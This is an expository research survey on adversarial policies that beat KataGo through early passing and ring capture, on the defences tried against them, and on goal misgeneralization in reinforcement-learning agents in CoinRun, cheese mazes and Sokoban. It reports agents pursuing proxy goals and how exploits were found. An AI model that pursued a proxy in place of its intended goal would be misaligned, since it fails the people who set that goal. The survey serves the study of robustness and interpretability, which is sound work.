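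Suppose Black has 30 stones around a corner with 40 empty points, plus 30 hopeless stones scattered over the rest of the board. White has 60 stones and controls everything else, but its area does not meet the strict standard of safety. The other 201 empty points touch both colours. Human players would remove Black's scattered stones, and White would win 291 to 70, before komi. Under the computer rules, the scattered stones stay on the board and neither player scores the 201 points, so Black wins 100 to 60. White can prevent this by capturing the scattered stones before passing.

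### Passing while behind

Wang and colleagues trained a small new network only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker chose its moves with a tree search much like AlphaZero's, except that KataGo's policy network supplied KataGo's replies. It learned to secure a corner and scatter stones elsewhere. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too and won on points.

The attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's policy without search, which plays at roughly the level of a weak professional, but it loses heavily to a human novice. Training the attacker took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

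Wang and colleagues conclude that KataGo's network misevaluated the position when it passed. In a sample of 250 games, the value head gave KataGo more than a 99.5 percent chance of winning after its last stone, but KataGo won only 1.2 percent of them. The network predicted a win by 135 points on average, when KataGo was one pass away from losing by 86. Passing is reasonable for a player that far ahead. If the policy had instead lost the scoring objective and learned to pass whenever the board looked settled, the value head might have predicted a loss while the policy passed.

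KataGo lost under rules that it had trained on and received as input, and the researchers had switched off its optional features for human-like play. It was therefore probably not playing by human scoring conventions, under which it would have won. But it may still have learned to estimate the score as if dead stones always came off the board. If so, it misread the position by relying on a proxy for the official score. That proxy would rarely be wrong in self-play if neither side fills the board with hopeless stones and then stops.

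Such networks can learn to avoid this error. The attacker's much smaller network predicted the final score to within about 2 points, while KataGo was typically off by 223, though the attacker had trained on exactly this kind of game. Much cruder attacks also sometimes worked. A program that placed stones at random around the edge won 45 percent of its games as White against KataGo's policy. An older KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that chose random legal moves.

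A little search removes the weakness. When KataGo searched with 8 visits per move, the attacker won 15 percent of games if it assumed that KataGo was still playing straight from its policy, and 88 percent if it simulated KataGo's search. At 16 visits the attacker won only 8 percent even when it simulated the search, and at 32 the attack failed. This is probably because the losing line is so short. After KataGo's pass, the search has to try only one reply, another pass, to reach a finished game and its true score. As with the faulty chess code that rewards a king on a1, the search can use the actual scoring rule, while the network has only a learned estimate.

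Wang and colleagues also built a defence that leaves the network unchanged. It forbids KataGo to pass until its only legal moves are inside its own provably safe territory. The attacker then lost all 1,600 test games, which confirms that the early pass was causing the defeats. However, the rule can make KataGo lose a game it could have won, because in some positions whoever moves first in a certain area loses stones there. In one such position, KataGo could have passed and won by 8.5 points, but the defence forced it to move and it lost by 25.5.

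### The ring attack

The researchers then repeated the training against the defended KataGo. The new attacker, trained with 14 percent as much computation as KataGo, found a different strategy, which they call the cyclic attack.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% of 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

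KataGo had the passing defence in the first two rows but not in the last two. The researchers estimate that it is superhuman above 128 visits, and ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The attacker begins with a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker builds a loose wall around the ring while KataGo collects points elsewhere. In one game Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189 with moves a beginner might have found. It played elsewhere and lost the whole ring and the game.

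The strategy is simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against a KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. The player also won after giving the program nine free stones. Other Go programs share the weakness. The attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo.

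### Why search does not help

For most of a lost game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the attacker captures the ring. Until then, a player that wanted to win and trusted the estimate would also leave the ring alone.

KataGo's search relies on the same network, so it finds the danger only if it follows the right moves nearly all the way to the capture, and the network does little to steer it toward them. After training against stronger searches, the attacker set longer traps. In its games against KataGo with modest search, KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. Against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves.

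More search still helps in some positions. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a correct move in eight of them. But in five positions from games that it had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

These results make it unlikely that distillation caused the weakness. If the search had found how to save the ring and the policy had not learned it, adding the search back would have solved the problem, as it did in the forgotten chess puzzles. In later years, KataGo's full training searches used 1,500 visits, about as many as the searches that failed in all ten positions. If such positions had come up in training, the policy targets would probably have contained the mistake. The ten positions were chosen because KataGo had gone wrong in them, so they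 do not show how often the targets would have been wrong.

In these defeats, the policy and the search make the same mistake in unfamiliar positions, as one view of misgeneralization predicts. Their shared value estimates are enough to explain this, even if the policy contains nothing like a search.

### Counting around a ring

David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggests a possible cause of the network's error in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, where Wu posts as lightvector. Networks like KataGo's may learn to judge a group by starting at one point and moving along it in every direction, counting liberties and eyes until the group ends. A ring has no end, so the network would continue around it and mistakenly count the same liberties repeatedly.

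For example, suppose a ring has 4 liberties and the stones around it have 7, so the ring will lose the race. A network that counts the ring's liberties twice gets 8 and evaluates the ring as safe. By Wu's estimate, this way of counting works on more than 99.9 percent of the data from natural games, so training does little to replace it with a better one.

Wu describes another rule of thumb in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. An eye is usually false, meaning it won't keep the group alive, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a ring, an eye that is false by this rule can be real, because the group's stones connect around the ring. The rule would therefore make a ring look too weak, while double counting would make it look too strong, so the network's trouble with rings may involve several faulty rules.

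Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the mistake in the network's activations. They made pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The change barely affected the true state of the game, including which groups were alive and what the best move was, but KataGo's evaluation changed a lot.

In layer 26 of the 40-block network, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly between the two positions across the whole board. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels differed when the researchers gave one ring position to versions of the network from before and after KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training. The channels showed no unusual response to a control pair of positions, in which the ring was already broken and the changed stone did not affect it.

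The activity in these channels is an effect of the mistake, but not necessarily its source. A channel that only carried the network's estimate of who is winning would behave the same way, because that estimate also changes when the ring breaks and when retraining corrects the judgement. The sign of the channels' activations also depends on whose turn it is, as expected if they track how well the player to move is doing. The researchers did not test the channels by patching, a method others had used on the ladder channel in Leela Zero.

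### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting about 0.08 percent of its self-play games from ring positions, including some that Wu had built to contrast rings with different numbers of liberties. The original attacker soon won only against networks using little or no search. After further training, the attacker won 47 percent of its games against KataGo's May 2023 network with 4,096 visits.

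Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One was nine rounds of training the defender against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the new defender. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which they trained from scratch by self-play until it reached about the level of the best humans when searching with 32,768 visits. In every case, an attacker newly trained against the defended program still won many games by capturing a ring.

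| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network from the nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

In the arms race, each defender quickly learned to beat the attacker it was training against, usually in more than 95 percent of games, and also beat the earlier attackers. It remained vulnerable to the next attacker, which might use a ring of a different size or a different group inside it. To a human, these variants look much alike and are about equally easy to stop. The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the final defender's computation, won 81 percent of games against that defender at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096.

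Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not use rings. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, apparently expecting to recapture one. The rules in force forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. The attacker won 91 percent of games this way against the December 2023 network with 512 visits, though the attack worked less often when KataGo searched more. KataGo's network receives the repetition rule as an input, but its predictions in these positions do not change when the rule does. The same shape is usually harmless in ordinary games, so the network may never have had to learn the exception.

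Ju and colleagues had more success by mixing transformer blocks with convolutional ones. They started games from 24 positions that already contained a ring and played each position 30 times against the original attacker. The attacker beat the purely convolutional network in 70 percent of the games and the mixed network in 24 percent. The mixed network also predicted more accurately which stones in the rings would survive. However, the attacker received no further training against either network, and such training can matter a lot. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer lost only 2.5 percent of games to the original attacker at 512 visits, but 78 percent to the retrained attacker at 65,536 visits.

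In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples. Wu still considers the problem fundamentally unsolved, since rings can combine with other features of a fight in too many ways to cover by adding examples. The KataGo project has also released networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses these networks, reports that they misread complicated fights less often. They may still be vulnerable to a newly trained ring attack, since the vision transformer also lost to ring attacks.

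### A missing concept, a shallow rule or too little data

Breaking a ring greatly changes KataGo's evaluation, so the network does respond to whether a ring is complete, but in the wrong way. It seems to lack a method of judging groups that works for any shape. This differs from the explanation given by Tseng and colleagues, who say that the networks fail to represent ring shapes that amateurs learn easily.

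The results of the defences fit better with a collection of shallow rules. A network that had learned to count each liberty once should handle a new ring about as well as a familiar one. Instead, the defended networks tended to handle the rings they had trained on and fail on others, as expected if they had only added exceptions to their old rules. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suggests that Leela Zero also relies on layers of rules of thumb rather than a correct general procedure for liberties, because it sometimes fails to detect that a large group is one move from capture.

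Gaps in the training data would explain why such rules survive. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play in particular, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions that expose its mistakes. But Ju and colleagues trained their networks on human games, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games from ring positions. Large rings are rare in human games too, so their rarity may matter more than where the games come from. That network was also much smaller than KataGo's, however, and may have lost some of those games because it was weaker.

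All three explanations concern how KataGo estimates which stones will survive, and therefore who will win. All are consistent with winning being its only goal. When the capture is one move away, KataGo's estimated chance of winning falls to almost zero, so it does evaluate losing the ring as losing the game. If the network lacks a concept, it can represent a lost game but fails to detect one of the ways to lose. More data of the right kind could then correct the estimate without changing the goal.

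If shallow rules caused the defeats, the network's estimate of winning is made up of features that usually accompany winning, such as groups that look safe by a faulty count. Turner similarly suggests that AlphaZero's learned parts pursue correlates of reward, but here the correlates are inside the estimate of the result. A policy could choose every move by that estimate and still pursue winning only in positions where those features do accompany winning.

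The defeats also do not show that the policy uses the estimate. A network that had only learned which moves are usual in such positions would leave the ring undefended too. Good moves can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues found that an early, much weaker KataGo network became harder to beat as the attacker adapted to stronger networks. They think the early network simply made many defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of them happened to save the threatened group.

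Researchers could use the channels in layer 26 to test whether the policy depends on the value estimate. They would take a position where a complete ring is in danger but one move would still save it, and replace the channels' activations with those from the matching position with a broken ring. If the value estimate fell and the policy began to favour the saving move, that would be evidence that both depend on the same judgement. If only the value estimate changed, the policy's neglect of the ring would need a separate explanation.

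## Does an actor represent the return that its critic estimates?

An actor has no search to imitate, so what it can learn about returns depends on how the algorithm uses the critic's estimates. The main algorithms use them in three ways.

### A baseline for each action

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The agent plays for a while with its current policy, and training then assigns each action it took an *advantage*, which measures how much better the action turned out than the critic had expected. The simplest estimate of the advantage is

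Â = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward for the step, and V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates before and after it. PPO usually blends this with estimates that use the rewards from more steps. If the critic estimates a return of 4 before a jump and 6 after it, and the jump itself earns nothing, the advantage is about 2. Training then maximizes the average of

min(ρ·Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â).

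Here ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a successful action from 0.30 increases the objective only until the probability reaches 0.36. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation, which takes little computation, to a limit on how far the policy can move in one update.

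This signal does not depend on the overall level of the return. If the critic had estimated 104 and 106 instead of 4 and 6, the jump's advantage would be the same, apart from discounting. The actor also receives no information about actions it did not try. Over many rounds, the actor tends to put all its probability on an action with any lasting lead, so its output after full training need not show how large the lead was.

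### Slopes of the critic

When an action is a continuous quantity, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, an algorithm can pass gradients from the critic into the actor. Deep deterministic policy gradient, or DDPG, from *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), works this way. The actor outputs a single action μ(s), and the critic estimates its value Q(s, μ(s)). *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) gives the actor's loss as the average of −Q(s, μ(s)), which training reduces by backpropagating through both networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) writes out the resulting gradient as the average of

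∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇μ(s), with a = μ(s).

The first factor is the slope of the critic's estimate as the action changes. The second shows how the actor's parameters affect its action.

Suppose the critic estimates the return of action a as 5 − (a − 0.6)², and the actor currently outputs 0.2. The slope there is 0.8, so training raises the action until it reaches 0.6, where the slope is zero. Adding 100 to the estimate would not change the slope or what the actor learns. Tripling the estimate would make the actor learn faster, but it would settle on the same action. The slopes contain information about the return, and each update supplies twenty of them for a robot with twenty joints, but a trained actor outputs only the action at which they are zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* notes that DDPG tends to overestimate values, so this may be an action whose return the critic overestimates.

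### Log-probabilities as values

A third group of algorithms uses the critic to construct a whole distribution over actions, then fits the actor to it. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced the algorithm known as SAC. It maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, and its target for the actor is

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Z.

The temperature α sets the weight of the bonus, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

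log π(a) = Q(a)/α − log Z.

Because log Z is the same for every action in a state, an actor that matches this target has log-probabilities equal to the action values, up to a scale factor and a per-state constant. The difference in value between two actions in the same state is α times the difference between their log-probabilities.

*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) multiplies the exponential factor by a prior, the actor's previous policy. This algorithm, MPO, then trains the actor on the result by cross-entropy, much as AlphaZero trains its policy head on visit counts. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a uniform prior gives the kind of objective that SAC uses.

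The table shows both targets for the three moves from the visit-count example, with a temperature of 0.1 and priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for MPO.

| Move | Value | SAC target | MPO target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.245 | 0.360 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.665 | 0.587 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.090 | 0.053 |

Given the temperature, one can recover B's lead over A from the SAC column as 0.1 · log(0.665/0.245) = 0.10. The MPO column is the same as the Gumbel target for these moves, and recovering values from it requires both the temperature and the prior. MPO also recalculates its temperature during training to keep the average change in the policy within a limit. Each round of MPO adds its values to the log-probabilities from the previous round, so small leads accumulate as they do in AlphaZero.

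An ideal SAC actor therefore inherits information about the objective, which can be read from its output without a probe. It holds less information than the cache in the model of the lever-pressing rats because its probabilities, like AlphaZero's visit counts, reveal only differences in value and not the constant.

SAC's critic also includes future bonuses for randomness in its values, so they are not quite returns. Suppose two corridors lead to equal rewards, but the first offers a choice between two equally good doors. That choice adds α·log 2 to the first corridor's value, so the ideal actor enters it twice as often as the second, although both earn the same reward.

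Haarnoja and colleagues note that the procedure is exact only when the algorithm can store a separate entry for every state and action. For continuous actions, they suggest an actor that outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, which has a single peak. If a car can pass an obstacle equally well on the left (action −1) or on the right (action +1), such an actor will usually settle on one side. With a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the log-probabilities of the two actions differ by 50. At a temperature of 0.1, applying the formula would make passing on the right appear worse by 5, even though both sides are equally good.

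PPO usually includes a small bonus for randomness too, which pulls its actor towards the same exponential form. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) gives the bonus a weight of 0.01 and scales rewards so that returns have a standard deviation of about 1. If the actor could set its probabilities freely in every state and training had fully settled, an action whose value was 0.05 higher than its rival's would be about 150 times as probable. We could then read differences in value from the probabilities again. But training rarely settles so completely, and nobody can tell from the probabilities alone how close it has come.

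### Inspecting an assembly line

These formulas concern the actor's output. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) examined what the actor's inner layers represent. They compared networks whose actor and critic share these layers with networks that keep the two separate. Separating them is necessary to learn what the actor's layers represent as a result of its own training alone.

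An agent on an imaginary assembly line inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. Correct decisions earn more reward than mistakes, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. The kinds of parts, their number and their order differ between levels.

An ideal actor needs only two internal states, "accept" and "reject", and can discard everything else it observes. An ideal critic needs different information. If every correct decision earns 1 and the agent makes no mistakes, the return is the number of parts left, whether or not the current part is defective. With up to ten parts, the critic needs ten internal states, and a body that serves both heads needs twenty. An actor that received only the critic's ten states could not identify a defective part. In the example, its best policy would be to reject everything, which keeps the episode going.

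The two compressed descriptions also differ in how they change over time. The critic's state counts down, so 7 always follows 8. The actor's state provides no information about the next one, because a good part may be followed by either a good or a defective one.

The example proves that an actor can be optimal without representing the return. It also suggests that representing the return could do harm, because the number of parts left helps to identify the level. An actor that recognizes its training levels may learn rules such as "in the level with three parts, reject the triangle", which fail everywhere else.

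### What the separate networks contained

Garcin and colleagues then trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. They measured the mutual information between a network's activations and various quantities, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For "value", they used the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect, not the critic's estimate of it. The table gives the results for PPO, relative to a network with a shared body.

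| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive states | +23% | −48% |
| The link between consecutive states | −96% | +324% |

Most of these results fit a division of labor in which the actor keeps information relevant to its actions and discards almost everything that connects one state to the next, while the critic does the opposite. Value information is the exception. The separate actor contained more of it than a body shared with the critic, even though the value loss trains the shared body directly and the separate actor had no value loss.

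In separated PPO, the critic can affect the actor only through the advantages. Garcin and colleagues considered two ways the advantages might add value information to the actor's representation. They might train the actor to extract this information from the screen, or they might change how the agent plays so that it visits states whose screens contain more information about the future return.

To decide between these, they divided the value information in the actor's activations by the value information in its observations. The ratio was 90.1 percent in the separated network and 89.3 percent in the shared body, a difference well within the margin of error. The observations had become more informative about value. The critic had therefore influenced which observations the agent received, but there was little sign that it had trained the actor to extract more of the value information in them.

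This removes the conflict with the theory and most of the reason to read the 37 percent as evidence that actors come to represent the return. The 90 percent is harder to interpret. The ideal actor in the theory discards whatever it doesn't need, but PPO's loss does not penalize a network for keeping extra information. The positions of enemies and obstacles predict the return and also matter for choosing a jump, so an actor that tracks them will contain information about the return even if it never combines them into an estimate. Testing an untrained network in the same way would show how much of the information survives without learning. The measurements also did not test whether the actor's choices depend on the information.

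Adding more value information to the actor did not reliably help. An extra training objective called MICo arranges a network's activations so that distances between states reflect differences in value. Applied to the separate PPO actor, it raised the extracted share of value information from 90.1 to 98.6 percent. It also raised the extracted share of information about the level's identity from 52.3 to 84.7 percent, and it generally made agents perform worse.

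### Adding value information on purpose

Phasic policy gradient, the algorithm of Cobbe and colleagues, deliberately puts value information into the actor. It keeps separate networks for the actor and the critic but gives the actor's network an extra value head. Training alternates between two phases. In the first, both networks learn as in PPO. In the second, the actor's network minimizes

½(V(s) − V_target)² + β·KL(π_old, π),

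averaged over stored states. The first term trains the extra head to predict the return. The second penalizes any change in the action probabilities, with β setting how strongly. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as distilling the value network into the policy's encoder while leaving the policy's outputs unchanged. Nothing else in the algorithm uses the extra head. A related method, *DNA* (2022), also keeps the two networks separate and transfers knowledge from the critic to the actor in a phase of its own.

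A probe for the return would succeed on such an actor because the designers trained the network to represent the return. By the end of the second phase, this new information has changed almost none of the actor's choices, since the penalty kept the probabilities nearly constant. The information can affect behaviour only if the next round of policy training builds on it.

An actor does seem to represent the return that its critic estimates. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents that learned from much less experience than PPO agents did in nearly every Procgen game, and they attribute this mainly to shared features rather than to a more accurate critic. This is indirect evidence that features that predict the return are useful to an actor. It does not show that the actor compares returns, since the same features can serve both to predict the return and to choose actions.

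Cobbe and colleagues also report that sharing parameters between actor and critic is critical in Procgen, whereas Garcin and colleagues found that separating them improved PPO's scores. Differences in training may explain the disagreement. Garcin and colleagues trained their separate critic for nine passes over each batch of experience and their separate actor for one, while they trained the shared network for three. Separate networks trained on the shared network's schedule might well have scored worse.

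The benefit of phasic policy gradient is hard to explain if an actor doesn't need value information. Its second phase uses the experience from 32 rounds of policy training at once, and Garcin and colleagues found that performance improved only when these batches were large and diverse. They suggest that an actor gains from learning facts that hold across all levels, and that it matters less whether those facts concern the return. Training the actor to predict how the game changes from step to step also helped when the batches were large.

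### Running through the wall

If an actor relies on its critic's estimate of the return, the two should still agree in unfamiliar situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) tested this in CoinRun, a Procgen game. A character starts on the left and must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

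When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and usually ignored the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

The critic had learned to predict the return from the wall at the end of the level. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Maps of which pixels most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

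An actor that maximized its critic's estimate would run to the wall and stop. A test of this used a permeable wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through, so an agent guided by it would stay there or turn back. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time.

Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The agent was rewarded for getting the coin, but the critic learned to associate the reward with the wall next to the coin, an association that fails if the coin is moved away. The actor learned from the critic's estimates, which rose during training as the agent moved right, so it learned to move right. That stops working if the wall is opened and no longer marks the end of the path. Even a critic that had correctly learned to value the coin could therefore have trained an actor that just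 runs right.

PPO's formula allows this because it makes actions more probable if they had positive advantages in states the agent visited, and moving right usually did. The actor doesn't have to learn which feature of the screen raised the critic's estimate.

The experiment is limited because no training episode continued beyond the wall, so both the critic's estimates and the actor's moves there are extrapolations. A test of behaviour also cannot rule out that the actor might contain its own return estimate that keeps rising to the right. But the critic's estimate does not control the actor's choices. The coin had no measurable effect on the critic, but it did affect the actor, which missed the coin less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible.

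The actor and critic heads shared a convolutional body. That body contained information about the wall, because the critic's output depended on it, but the actor kept running anyway. A value probe on this body could have been accurate without revealing anything about the actor's goal, as in the invented network with a standing and a pattern score.

### Cheese and corners in a maze

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of these networks, which has 3.5 million parameters and was trained on mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five corner. Alex Turner, who had argued that trained networks may pursue correlates of reward, supervised the project.

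When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two places divide. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted whether it would with 82.4 percent accuracy, so the choice is not random.

The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to reach it. The discounted return depends on the number of steps, not on the straight-line distance, which ignores walls. An agent that compared returns would also never choose an empty corner over the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby prompts the agent to pursue it, and that the network has several goals whose influence depends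 on the situation.

The researchers found part of the mechanism about halfway through the network. Of the 128 channels there, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, 11 track the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with those from other mazes and checked whether the most probable action changed at the square where the routes divide. It changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels influence the action mainly, though not entirely, through the cheese's position.

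Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. This worked best near the usual route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

Here, changing an internal representation redirects behaviour in the corresponding way, as causal inheritance requires. However, the representation is of a place, not a return. In training, going to that place always produced the reward, so the actor could succeed without estimating how much the cheese was worth or how long it would take to reach.

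Another intervention supports this reading. The researchers recorded the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, as if it could no longer see the cheese. Adding the difference, so that it was present twice, had no effect. If the difference encoded the cheese's value, doubling it might be expected to make the agent more likely to head for the cheese, although the signal could already have been at its maximum.

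The actor and critic share a body in this network too, so the critic's training may have created the channels. Researchers could check the critic's output while they edit the activations. If the critic's estimate rose as the agent approached the false cheese, the two heads would be using the same signal, unlike in CoinRun.

### Training on the levels that tell goals apart

In CoinRun, the proxy persisted because no training level distinguished it from the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the levels, the agents got much better at pursuing it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how many such levels training needs and whether they can be found automatically.

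Ordinary training maximizes the average return, and rare levels hardly affect an average. Suppose that an agent earns 1 for finding the cheese in a maze, and that the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1 percent of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could therefore produce this agent.

*Regret* is the gap between an agent's return in a level and the best possible return there. In a maze where the cheese is not in the corner, the corner-seeking agent's regret is close to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider training against an adversary that chooses levels to maximize the agent's regret. The adversary would keep choosing these mazes until the agent went to the cheese. They prove that if an agent comes within 0.01 of the best result against an ideal adversary, its average return is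 within 0.01 of optimal for any mixture of the available levels.

Real adversaries have to find the levels and estimate the regret. The researchers tested PPO agents in three grid worlds, using methods that store high-regret levels and train on them repeatedly. In two of the worlds, ordinary training led to goal misgeneralization until about 10 percent of the levels separated the goal from the proxy. In the maze with cheese usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when only 1 percent of the levels did so. The most flexible method also edits levels, and in this test it was given the exact value of the best possible return. It performed well in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goal from the proxy.

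When the best possible return in a level was not known exactly, the methods estimated it from the highest return the agent had achieved there. This failed in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests and earns a reward for each chest. In the levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy, keys are plentiful and chests are scarce, so the agent rarely earned a high return by chance. The estimated regret was too low, and the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

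A critic estimates the return under the current policy, so it does not give the return under the best possible policy. If the agent always goes to the corner, even a perfectly accurate critic will predict a return of zero in a maze where the cheese is elsewhere, and the agent will get zero.

These experiments measured returns, not the networks' internals. An actor that finds the cheese in every maze could be following a signal for the cheese's position, as in the network Mini and colleagues studied. When each maze has one piece of cheese, following that signal and maximizing the return lead to the same moves.

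## Can an actor learn to plan toward a goal without a search to imitate?

The actors in CoinRun and the cheese maze could do well by heading for one place on the screen. That isn't enough in Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player walks around a walled grid and has to get every box onto a target square. The player can push a box by walking into it but can't pull one, so a box in a corner stays there and a single careless push can make a level unsolvable. The experiments below mostly use levels with four boxes on an eight-by-eight board.

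In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) to play Sokoban without a search or a model of the game. The most studied version has three layers with 32 channels each, and each channel is a grid of numbers the same size as the board. The network runs through its layers three times before each move. It carries its activations over to the next move, so it can continue a computation it began earlier.

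An actor head and a critic head both read the last layer. For each action the agent took, training shifts the actor's parameters in the direction

(g − v) · ∇log π(a),

where g is the return that followed, v is the critic's estimate of it, and π(a) is the probability the actor gave the action. As in PPO, the actor gets only one number about each action it took.

After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99 percent of the test levels. A ResNet, a deep convolutional network without memory, solved 96 percent, an agent designed to simulate future moves solved 84 percent, and a recurrent network without the grid layout solved 74 percent. When Guez and colleagues gave the DRC extra time to compute by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5 percent more of the harder levels.

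Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, which leaves open what the network does with the extra time. A commenter on *Pacing Outside the Box*, a forum post about a replica of the DRC, asked whether the network might just be extracting more complex features from the board, as a deeper network would. Researchers had to examine the network's internals to find out.

### Reading and redirecting a plan

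*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for planning. The agent has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does. A second set predicted the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. Each probe used only the activations at its own square, yet did far better than a probe on the raw board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In several examples, a route grew from both ends at once, or the agent replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked. As the agent was made to wait for five steps, the decoded plan matched its later moves more closely.

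To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. Making these edits in the last layer led the agent to walk the long way in 98.8 percent of trials, compared with 27.8 percent for random vectors of similar size. The corresponding edits for boxes led it to push a box the long way in 80.6 percent of trials, compared with 4.1 percent. In some examples, the rest of the decoded plan changed to fit the edit.

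Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found similar plans in their own DRC on difficult standard levels. A probe predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with about 90 percent accuracy. They also found that the agent often walks in a circle before it touches a box, even though every step reduces its reward by 0.1, which helps to answer the commenter. The agent gets 10 for solving a level and 1 for each box it places on a target, so a few extra steps lose little reward if they prevent a push that would make the level unsolvable.

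During these circles, the decoded plan improved about 1.6 times as fast as at comparable moments elsewhere. Forcing the actor to wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The actor therefore uses the extra time to work out the pushes.

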